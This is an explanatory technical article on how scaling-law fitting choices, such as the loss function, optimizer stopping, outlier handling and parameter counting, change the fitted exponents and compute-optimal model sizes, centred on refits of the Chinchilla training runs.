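# How fitting methods change scaling-law exponents and compute-optimal allocations

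## How a scaling law is fitted and turned into a compute allocation

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from the resources used to train it. For language models, the usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Developers train a set of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to models that cost hundreds or thousands of times more to train. They rely on the curve because the largest models are normally too expensive to train twice.

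Developers also use the curve to decide how large a model to train, and on how many tokens, with a fixed amount of training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Write N for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D for the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass, where the model produces its prediction, takes about 2N operations per token. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) explains that the backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and doubling the model's size at a fixed budget halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The 6ND estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *Training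 Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

### From the loss formula to the best split

The study by Hoffmann and colleagues is better known as the Chinchilla paper, after the model it produced. It introduced the formula that most later work fits, the additive form:

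L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while the loss exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces the first term by about 21%. With β = 0.28, doubling the data reduces the second by about 18%. The exponents have to be fitted because theory gives only loose guidance on their values. Results for two-layer networks suggest α = 1/2, and known convergence rates for training algorithms make 1/2 the best case for β.

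Once the five parameters are known, the best split follows by calculus. The budget fixes D = C/(6N), so the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, then multiplying through by N, leaves a balance between the two penalties:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, a 1% increase in model size and a 1% increase in data lower the loss by the same amount. If one of them lowered it by more, moving compute in that direction would pay. Putting D = C/(6N) back into the balance and collecting the powers of N gives

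N^(α+β) = (αA/(βB))·(C/6)^β

and therefore

N* = G·(C/6)^a and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent a, which sets how fast the optimal model size grows with compute, has the *data* exponent β in its numerator. When β is large, the data penalty shrinks quickly as tokens are added, so a modest increase in tokens keeps it in balance with the size penalty, and most of the new compute can go into model size. E does not appear in the allocation formula, but it still affects the allocation indirectly, because an error in E shifts the fitted values of the other four parameters.

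So a depends on nothing except the ratio of the two loss exponents. The number of tokens per parameter is a different matter:

D*/N* = (βB/(αA))^(2/(α+β))·(C/6)^(b−a)

The best number of tokens per parameter depends on the ratio of B to A, raised to a large power. The Chinchilla paper's exponents sum to 0.62, which makes that power about 3.2. Doubling B with everything else fixed would raise the best number of tokens per parameter about ninefold but leave the exponent a unchanged, so two analysts can agree on how allocation scales and still recommend very different models.

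Small differences in the exponent a also matter because developers extrapolate to much larger compute budgets. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the best model becomes 63 times larger with a = 0.45, 100 times larger with a = 0.50 and 158 times larger with a = 0.55. Tokens per parameter change by factors of about 2.5, 1 and 0.4, respectively. A laboratory whose small models did best at 20 tokens per parameter would plan its large run at about 50, 20 or 8, depending on which exponent it fitted.

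### Three ways to estimate the exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated a and b in three ways, which later papers refer to by number.

Approach 1 uses whole training curves. The team trained models of various sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, four times each, with the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) decaying over horizons that differed by up to a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated each curve to get the loss at any level of compute. Small models have lower loss at first because each step takes less compute, but larger models do better as compute grows. The lower envelope of all the curves gives the best loss at each compute budget. At 1,500 budgets, the team recorded the model size on the envelope and the number of tokens used to train it, then fitted power laws to those points.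 The fitted exponents were a = 0.50 for model size and b = 0.50 for tokens.

In Approach 2 the analyst fixes the budget first. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each, giving every model just the number of tokens that used up the budget. Loss plotted against model size at one budget makes an IsoFLOP curve, shaped like a valley. To find the bottom, the analyst fits a parabola in log N,

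L = p·(log N)² + q·log N + r

and reads off log N* = −q/(2p). One such minimum per budget gives nine points, and a straight-line regression of log N* on log C has slope a. Hoffmann and colleagues got a = 0.49 and b = 0.51. All of this needs only ordinary polynomial fits, which helps explain why, according to Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used it, though the same study shows that the parabola introduces a bias.

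Approach 3 fits the additive form directly to the final losses and then applies the algebra above. The analyst looks for the five parameters that minimize

Σ Huber( log L̂(Nᵢ, Dᵢ) − log Lᵢ )

where L̂ is the formula's prediction, Lᵢ is the measured loss of run i and the sum goes over all runs. Working with logarithms turns errors into proportions, so a residual of 0.01 means a miss of about 1%. The Huber loss of a residual r is r²/2 when |r| is at most δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) beyond that. Doubling a small error quadruples its cost, while doubling a large one only about doubles it, so a few bad runs cannot drag the whole curve towards them. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ = 0.001. That is strict, since any run that the formula misses by more than a tenth of a percent already falls in the linear part. They report that larger values made the formula follow the small runs too closely and predict large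 held-out runs poorly, and that smaller values changed nothing.

Two further devices make the search workable. A, B and E must be positive, and a general-purpose optimizer has no reason to respect that. The team therefore searched over their logarithms and wrote the prediction as

log L̂ = log( exp(log E) + exp(log A − α·log N) + exp(log B − β·log D) )

This is the log-sum-exp form. It fits the logarithms of E, A and B, so all three stay positive whatever values the optimizer tries. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the fitting loss with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that improves the parameters step by step from a starting point, using the slope of the loss and a running estimate of its curvature. L-BFGS can settle in a local minimum, where the fit is better than at nearby points but worse than the best fit overall. To reduce this risk, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and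 kept the best fit. The grid combined five values each for α and β between 0 and 2, five for log E between −1 and 1, and six each for log A and log B between 0 and 25.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) explains why fitting the five parameters is "surprisingly fragile". A and B can run to hundreds or thousands while the exponents are fractions, which unbalances the search. The fitting loss is also very flat near its minimum, so an optimizer may stop early. The parameters can also offset one another, so quite different sets of values fit the same runs almost equally well.

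The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with a = 0.46 and b = 0.54 (the rounded α and β give 0.45 and 0.55). To put a range around each exponent, the team used a bootstrap, refitting on 100 random draws of 80% of the data and reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results. The table shows these ranges beside the token counts that each approach implies for a compute-optimal model, the one with the lowest loss for its training budget.

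| Method | a (10th to 90th percentile) | b | Tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model | Tokens for a 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion | 26.5 trillion |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The three sets of exponents are comparable, as Hoffmann and colleagues said, but for a trillion-parameter model they imply amounts of training data that differ by more than a factor of four. The narrow bootstrap range for Approach 3 doesn't show that its exponents are accurate, because a bootstrap measures the variation due to which runs were included in the fit and misses any error that recurs in every resample. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) established that the fit had such an error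 because the optimizer stopped too early.

### The choices along the way

Anyone who reports a value for a has by then made a long series of decisions. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and drew up a checklist of them. The main ones are these:

- Which formula to fit. Some analysts set α = β in the additive form, which fixes a at 0.50 before they have looked at any data. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two penalties to an extra fitted power. The algebra for the best split stays the same, but the fitted values of A, B, α and β change, and so does the recommendation.
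- What counts as a parameter and as compute. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The difference is small for large models and considerable for small ones.
- Which models to train: how many, how large, on how many tokens, and with what learning rate and schedule. Most of the surveyed papers that gave a number used fewer than 50 data points per fit.
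- Which measurements to take from each run. An analyst can use only the final loss or add checkpoints from the middle of training, which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends, and can smooth, interpolate or drop outliers.
- Which fitting loss to minimize. Squared error, absolute error and Huber loss are all in use, on raw or logarithmic losses. Even among users of the Huber loss δ varies; Videau and colleagues set it at 0.05, fifty times the Chinchilla value.
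- Which optimizer to run, from which starting points, and when to let it stop.

Readers often cannot find out how a scaling law was fitted. Only 28 of the 51 papers described their curve fitting, and 19 came with analysis code. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) observe in *Ambiguous Fits* that researchers have put most of their effort into the earlier stages, from designing the runs to evaluating them, and have largely treated the fit as routine.

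### Two recommendations that disagreed

These decisions might have stayed a technicality if the two best-known studies had not reached incompatible conclusions. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, without embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. They did not use the additive form. Their formula for size and data,

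L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

has no constant term E, and it makes the benefit of extra data depend on the size of the model. For the allocation they relied on the measured trend in the best model size, with compute adjusted for batch size (the amount of text per training step), and they checked it against a separate formula in model size and training steps, which predicted an exponent of 0.71. Their advice was to spend most new compute on a larger model and to stop training while its loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle.

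With an exponent of 0.73, a 10,000-fold increase in compute calls for a model about 830 times larger but only 12 times more data. Models from the following years also favored size over data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. At 10^21 FLOPs, the Kaplan rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and their Approach 1 gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss. For Gopher's compute budget, their three approaches gave optimal sizes between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter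 comes from this ratio. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the difference between the two studies, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) later traced it mainly to other features of the set-up. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget but much weaker evidence for any particular exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale, and they never trained the 40-billion-parameter model that their Approach 3 recommended.

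## Refitting the published Chinchilla training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues plotted their training runs but did not publish a table of the losses. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, reported recovering 245 of the 400 or more runs from one of the figures and refitting the additive form. Their dataset has since become a common test case for fitting methods, and Li and colleagues used it in their survey.

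### Recovering the runs from a figure

The figure shows each run as a dot, with training compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and loss as color. The PDF stores the dots as drawing instructions instead of pixels, so a program can read their exact positions and colors. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the figure to SVG, a text format for such drawings, and used the axis labels to turn positions into FLOPs and parameter counts. The number of tokens then follows from C ≈ 6ND.

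Some error remains. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so the team assumed the middle of each label marked its value. The color scale has 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, which limits the precision of the loss to about 0.01. Neighboring shades differ by about 0.36% in loss, so a reading error alone can push a run into the linear part of the Huber loss.

Five runs near 10^19 FLOPs had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain these outliers and left them out of their main fit, which therefore uses 240 runs.

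### The two fits side by side

Otherwise they followed the original procedure, with the same fitting loss, δ and grid of starting points. The standard errors in the table come from 4,000 bootstrap resamples.

| Parameter | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.6934 |
| A | 482.01 (124.58) | 406.4 |
| B | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 410.7 |
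| α | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.3392 |
| β | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.2849 |
| a | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.454 |

Besiroglu and colleagues list 0.454 for the original fit, but the original exponents give 0.456, just outside the interval of 0.454 to 0.455 that Hoffmann and colleagues published.

The exponent for model size barely changes. Nearly all of the correction is in E and β, the only parameters that differ significantly when tested individually. B is five times larger in the new fit, but its standard error is so large that the difference is not significant.

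Near the middle of the data, the two fits predict almost the same loss. For a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the new fit predicts 2.633 and the original 2.635. The original attributes more of this loss to limited data and less to irreducible loss, and its data term shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows. The predictions diverge as models and datasets grow, and in the limit of unlimited size and data, the new fit predicts a loss of 1.82 and the original 1.69.

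### Rounding and early stopping

The Chinchilla paper gives β as 0.28. After publishing a first version of their replication, Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise value of 0.2849 in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source files. The small difference matters because the formula raises D, which is typically around 10^11, to this power. Using 0.28 overestimates the data term by about 13%, since (10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13. For the billion-parameter model above, the rounded parameters predict a loss of 2.695, more than 2% above the loss predicted by either of the unrounded fits.

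Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, which is higher when the observed losses are more probable under the formula. The log-likelihood was 562 for the rounded parameters, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the new fit, so rounding accounts for most of the misfit. The remaining difference of 42 is far too large to be chance (p ≈ 10^−16) and comes from a mistake in the optimization.

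Hoffmann and colleagues wrote their fitting loss as a sum over runs, but their code took the average. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but makes every change in the fitting loss about 400 times smaller. Even the summed loss was small. At δ = 0.001, a run that the formula misses by 1% adds only about 0.00001 to it. Optimizers like L-BFGS normally stop when their progress falls below a preset threshold, so the search ended before it reached the best fit. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared. Other researchers could hardly have found the cause from the paper, because the printed formula was correct.

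The Huber loss cannot have been the main reason that Approach 3 favored smaller models than Approaches 1 and 2, because the refit keeps the same loss function and still agrees with those two approaches. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed the difference and attributed it to the loss function. They thought the Huber loss treated the low-compute runs as outliers and so gave more weight to the high-compute runs, where the best model size seemed to grow more slowly.

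### The interval that was too narrow

The published range for a, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was only 0.001 wide. In the refit, a has a standard error of 0.018, which makes the corresponding range about 0.046 wide, or 46 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so Hoffmann and colleagues, who had a few hundred runs, would have needed about 2,100 times as many as the 240 in the refit, or about 500,000, to get the range they published.

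Early stopping also explains why the bootstrap resamples gave nearly identical estimates. On each resample, the optimizer stopped while the parameters were still close to the same starting values. The agreement between estimates therefore had little to do with how well the data constrained the exponent.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) tested whether errors in reading the colors had widened Epoch's interval by decoding a different figure from the Chinchilla paper, the one with the IsoFLOP curves. The loss is on an axis in that figure, so Sun and Xiao could recover it from the positions of the dots. Their 115 runs gave a ≈ 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the converged fit instead of searching afresh. This differs slightly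 from Borgeaud's account, but the starting point should matter little if the optimizer then runs to convergence, so both explanations seem to depend on the optimizer hardly moving.

### What the two fits recommend

Chinchilla's own compute budget is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs. Putting the new parameters into the allocation formula gives

G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.120

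N* = 0.120 × (9.8 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 73 billion parameters

The remaining compute is enough for 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. With the original unrounded estimates, G is 1.30 and a is 0.4565, so the best model has 41 billion parameters and is trained on 2.41 trillion tokens, or 59 per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues give round figures of 20 and 70 for these two ratios. The rounded exponents from the body of the Chinchilla paper give an even more extreme result of 32 billion parameters and 93 tokens per parameter.

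The corrected Approach 3 gives almost exactly the model that DeepMind trained, so the three approaches now largely agree. If the new curve is right, training the 41-billion-parameter model from the wrong fit would have raised the final loss by only 0.003, equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute.

The correction matters more for work that used the fitted formula itself. Besiroglu and colleagues list several examples, including a study of the best model size when the cost of serving users is included, a widely read essay about running out of training data, and some of Epoch's own forecasts. For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, the new fit is still compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

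### Five outliers and a different fitting loss

The close match with Chinchilla depends on leaving out the five outliers. When Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit with all 245 runs, they got β = 0.452 with a standard error of 0.054, and the standard error of B grew to almost five times B. The fitted exponents give a = 0.567. At Chinchilla's budget, the best model would have 124 billion parameters and about 6 tokens per parameter. The appendix lists a = 0.512 and 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit, but neither figure follows from the fitted values printed there.

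The case against the original fit still holds, because that fit describes the data significantly worse than the refit whether or not the outliers are included. There is also a good argument for excluding the outliers, since the additive form fits badly at such low token counts and no developer would plan a large run there. Still, excluding these five runs out of 245 changes the recommended number of tokens per parameter by a factor of three.

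Czech and colleagues got similar exponents when they used the Chinchilla data to check their fitting software. They took 217 runs with budgets below 10^21 FLOPs and varied the fitting loss. The last two columns of the table below show the allocation formula's results for each fit at Chinchilla's budget.

| Fit | Runs | α | β | a | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
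| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers out | 240 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | 73 billion | 18 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers in | 245 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.567 | 124 billion | 6 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error on the loss | 217 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.567 | 126 billion | 6 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error on the log of the loss | 217 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 114 billion | 8 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 217 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 118 billion | 7 |

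On the same data, fitting the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself changes a by only 0.01. The Huber fit has noticeably lower α and β than the logarithmic fit but gives the same a, because a depends only on the ratio of α to β.

The gap between these values and Epoch's 0.513 is much larger and has more than one cause. Czech and colleagues used a different subset of the runs and different fitting losses. Their squared-error fits have values of E, α and β close to those from Epoch's fit that included the outliers, so the outliers probably explain part of the gap. The missing high-compute runs may explain some of the rest.

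The agreement between the approaches is also less certain than Epoch's main fit suggests. Czech and colleagues applied the parabolas of Approach 2 to the recovered Chinchilla runs, extrapolated to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs and compared the result with a direct fit of the additive form to the same data. The split that the parabolas recommended would waste 37.9% of the compute, according to the direct fit. This figure fell to 12.5% after they filtered out points far to one side of a curve's minimum and budgets whose curves had no clear valley.

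### Dropping the formula

All of these fits assume that the additive form is right. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this form has little theoretical support and fits poorly. They replaced it with a small neural network that predicts the loss from model size and data. They trained it on Epoch's dataset without the five outliers, using 20 random splits that each held out a fifth of the runs for validation. Its mean squared error on the held-out runs was almost half that of the additive form.

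To get an allocation, they had the network predict the loss over a fine grid of model sizes and token counts, found the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted straight lines to the logarithms. This gave a = 0.482 and b = 0.504, against 0.513 and 0.487 from the additive form. The network's exponents do not quite add up to 1 because the two lines were fitted separately. The results are close given how different the methods are, but with the network's exponents the best number of tokens per parameter rises slightly with compute instead of falling slightly.

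Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted a separate curve in D for each model size. The data exponent mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6 and averaged 0.41, whereas the additive form requires the same β for every size. Separate curves have many more free parameters, so they should fit better anyway, but this much variation suggests that a single β is a simplification.

Their method also has weaknesses. They usually had to trim the range of compute by hand before fitting the lines, and they report that the scaling-law parameters were sensitive to the chosen range in nearly all of their fits. There is also no particular reason to trust a network trained on small runs at a budget hundreds of times larger, where developers need predictions. The additive form at least makes a definite prediction at that scale.

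### How much do errors in the parameter counts matter?

The most optimistic of the later studies examines the values of N, the models' parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reported that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match the architectures listed beside them. A standard formula, which uses details such as the number of layers and their width, gives a different count from the printed one for all 50 models. The difference is 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of four, matches the printed count for 44 of the 50.

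They ran Epoch's fitting code with each of the three sets of counts. None of the five fitted parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio was slightly steadier with the standard formula, falling by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the printed counts.

Then they distorted the counts on purpose to see what it would take to break the result:

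- Multiplying every count by the same factor leaves α alone, because A absorbs the change. The recommended ratio shifts up or down but keeps the same trend.
- Adding the same number to every count does change the trend. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481. If β stays near 0.366, a falls from about 0.65 to 0.43.
- An error that grows or shrinks with model size also changes the trend. If the recorded count is proportional to N^s, the fitted exponent becomes α/s, so counts that exaggerate the differences between models make α too low.
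- Random errors mostly widen the confidence intervals, though large ones also push up the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

Adding a constant to the parameter counts distorts the fit so much because it hardly changes the count of a 10-billion-parameter model but can nearly double that of the smallest, 42-million-parameter model. This makes the small models look closer in size to the large ones than they are, so the fitted exponent must be steeper to explain the same differences in loss. Including or excluding the embeddings has a similar effect.

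Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's recommendation. The evidence supports this conclusion with respect to the ambiguity they found in the parameter counts. But they varied only those counts and kept Epoch's data and fitting code, so their tests provide little evidence about the choices that moved the recommendation from 18 tokens per parameter to 6.

### One set of experiments

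All of these refits use data from the same DeepMind experiments, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among separate experiments would be. For example, if the learning rates suited some model sizes better than others, the error is in every recovered loss, and no optimizer or bootstrap can remove it. A refit also can't show whether β would be the same with another dataset or architecture. The IsoFLOP runs stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, about 1/200 of Chinchilla's budget, so the recommendations for Chinchilla's scale are extrapolations however carefully the analyst fits the curve. It would take new training runs to find out whether the five outliers were badly trained or whether the loss really behaves that way when a model sees very little data.

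## Changing one choice at a time in new training runs and model collections

New training runs allow researchers to change the experiment while keeping the curve-fitting method the same. Porian and colleagues did this to learn why the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents differ. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs with budgets of up to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. They started from a set-up close to Kaplan's and corrected it in steps. At each step, they estimated the exponent *a* with essentially the same variant of Approach 2. They interpolated between the losses at each budget instead of fitting a parabola, then fitted the usual straight line.

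### From Kaplan's exponent to Chinchilla's

Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 includes a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues first tried to reproduce the uncorrected exponent, 0.88. RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, in the table below, are collections of web text.

| Set-up | a on RefinedWeb (95% interval) | a on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
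| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction, counting the model's last layer, needed no retraining. This layer turns the model's internal vector into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary here. It holds 4.8 million of the smallest model's 5.2 million parameters, but only 8% of the largest model's. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both model size and compute, which understates the compute needed to train the smallest model by a factor of about 16 and the largest by only about 8%. At a small nominal compute budget, small models therefore got much more training than the budget should have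 allowed. This made the estimated best model size too small at small budgets, so the fitted line of best size against compute was too steep.

The second problem was the warmup, the early part of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For small models, that was about as long as the whole compute-optimal run, or longer, so they needed extra tokens to finish it. As a result, the best model size at small budgets again came out too small. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter.

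Next they tested the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had favored. Kaplan's learning rate decayed over 131 billion tokens, but no compute-optimal run at this scale used more than 10 billion, so the rate hardly fell. Giving every run its own full decay roughly doubled the experiment's compute and lowered the allocation exponent a by only 0.03, but it reduced the loss substantially, and this benefit persisted at larger budgets.

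The last correction was to the optimizer settings. With Kaplan's batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues used 642 small training runs to find good settings, then fitted a formula for batch size and learning rate as a function of model size. The formula set batches of about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest. They also adjusted β₂, which controls how long the optimizer averages over past gradients, because small batches need a longer average. These runs used a constant learning rate, so they should be compared with the shorter-warmup row, where the rate was also nearly constant. Tuning lowered a from 0.602 to 0.497.

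As a check, they kept the tuned optimizer but went back to the long warmup and to leaving the last layer uncounted. This gave an exponent of 0.717, close to Kaplan's corrected 0.73.

Almost none of the fall in a from 0.835 to 0.497 is due to curve fitting. Anyone with the original losses could correct for the uncounted layer, but removing the errors caused by the warmup and batch size requires new training runs. The usual statistics don't reveal either kind of error. The straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size when a was 0.835, and 99.7% when it was 0.497.

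The final figure calls for caution for two reasons. First, Porian and colleagues tuned the settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might bias the result toward that ratio. They estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would change the exponent a by less than 0.032, moving it further from Kaplan's value. Second, their largest compute budget was about 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, but extrapolating their final fitted line to Chinchilla's budget gives a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size.

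### How much the embeddings explain on their own

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about counting, mostly with algebra. If models keep the same ratio of width to depth as they grow, the parameters outside the embeddings increase with the cube of the width, while the embeddings increase only in proportion to it. Writing N for the non-embedding parameters, this gives

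N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

and the models in the Chinchilla paper fit this well with ω ≈ 47,500. Pearce and Song put N_total into the additive form, used Epoch's corrected constants and worked out the best N for each amount of non-embedding compute.

The result is no longer a power law. For very large models, the embeddings hardly matter and the exponent is the usual β/(α+β), or 0.51. For very small ones, the embeddings make up nearly the whole model, so the size penalty falls only as N^(−α/3) and the exponent is β/(α/3+β), or 0.76. In between, the local slope is higher than at either end, and by their formula it nearly reaches 1 at about 2 million non-embedding parameters. They approximated Kaplan's range with 20 simulated models, from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. A straight line fitted over that range has a slope of 0.78, or 0.74 with Chinchilla's original constants.

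They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave a = 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's raised the exponent a from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

The two studies can't both be right about how much the counting explains. If the counting alone produces an exponent of 0.74 or more, it accounts for the whole shift to 0.73 without the warmup, but Porian and colleagues needed both the counting and the warmup to get to 0.717.

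Porian and colleagues' runs are better evidence on the shares than the algebra, because the algebra assumes that the additive form holds for models about 100 times smaller than any in the Chinchilla data.

### Refitting three datasets choice by choice

Li and colleagues tested many more choices, drawn from every part of their checklist, on up to three datasets: the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian and colleagues' runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They mostly plot the results as lines without listing exponents, so the effects can only be ranked roughly.

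The selection of runs and the learning rate changed the allocation most. For compute budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimum below 18, and fitting only runs with at least 22 gave an optimum above 22. Leaving out models larger than about 100 million parameters also changed the recommended allocation a lot.

Li and colleagues compared using the best learning rate found for each run with using a single rate for all models, and the results varied dramatically. Surprisingly, pooling the runs from every learning rate gave nearly the same law as picking the best one each time. They advise fixing the learning rate or setting it by a formula, because a coarse search gets closer to the true optimum for some models than for others, which adds noise. Porian and colleagues' formula fits this advice. A single fixed rate may give a steadier fit,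 but it is riskier because the best rate in Li and colleagues' runs was four times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

Their runs have weaknesses that probably exaggerate some of these effects. They used a batch of about a million tokens for every model size, twice Kaplan's. The shortest runs lasted 100 steps, and 50 of those steps were warmup. The 300-million and 1-billion-parameter models each had only one training length.

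The other choices had smaller or less consistent effects:

- **Counting.** Leaving the embeddings out of N changed the law substantially on Porian and colleagues' data, and increasingly so at large scales. Leaving them out of compute alone made little difference.
- **Formula.** Forcing α = β, and so a = 0.50, brought the fit closer to Chinchilla's published law on all three datasets. Kaplan's formula repeatedly gave an optimal dataset of one token.
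- **Starting points.** On the recovered Chinchilla runs, starting from the published parameters returned almost the same parameters, although the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit. On Li and colleagues' own data, the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's.
- **Optimizer.** Many of the algorithms and settings reached similar solutions, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern.
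- **Fitting loss.** Switching between squared, absolute and Huber errors mattered less than most other choices, but the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range.

How closely a fit matches Chinchilla's published law is a poor test of the fit, because Epoch traced that law to an optimizer that stopped too early. Li and colleagues often use the law as a reference.

The choice of formula can matter more on other data. Videau and colleagues examined Farseer, a public collection of training runs, and used the slopes of the loss to estimate directly how the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute. This ratio fell as compute grew, with an exponent of about −0.14. Their own formula gave an exponent of −0.11, and the additive form gave +0.03. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the ratio falls to about a quarter of its starting value under the direct estimate but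 rises by about a third under the additive form. On another dataset, their formula gave a rising ratio, so the direction of the trend can differ between datasets.

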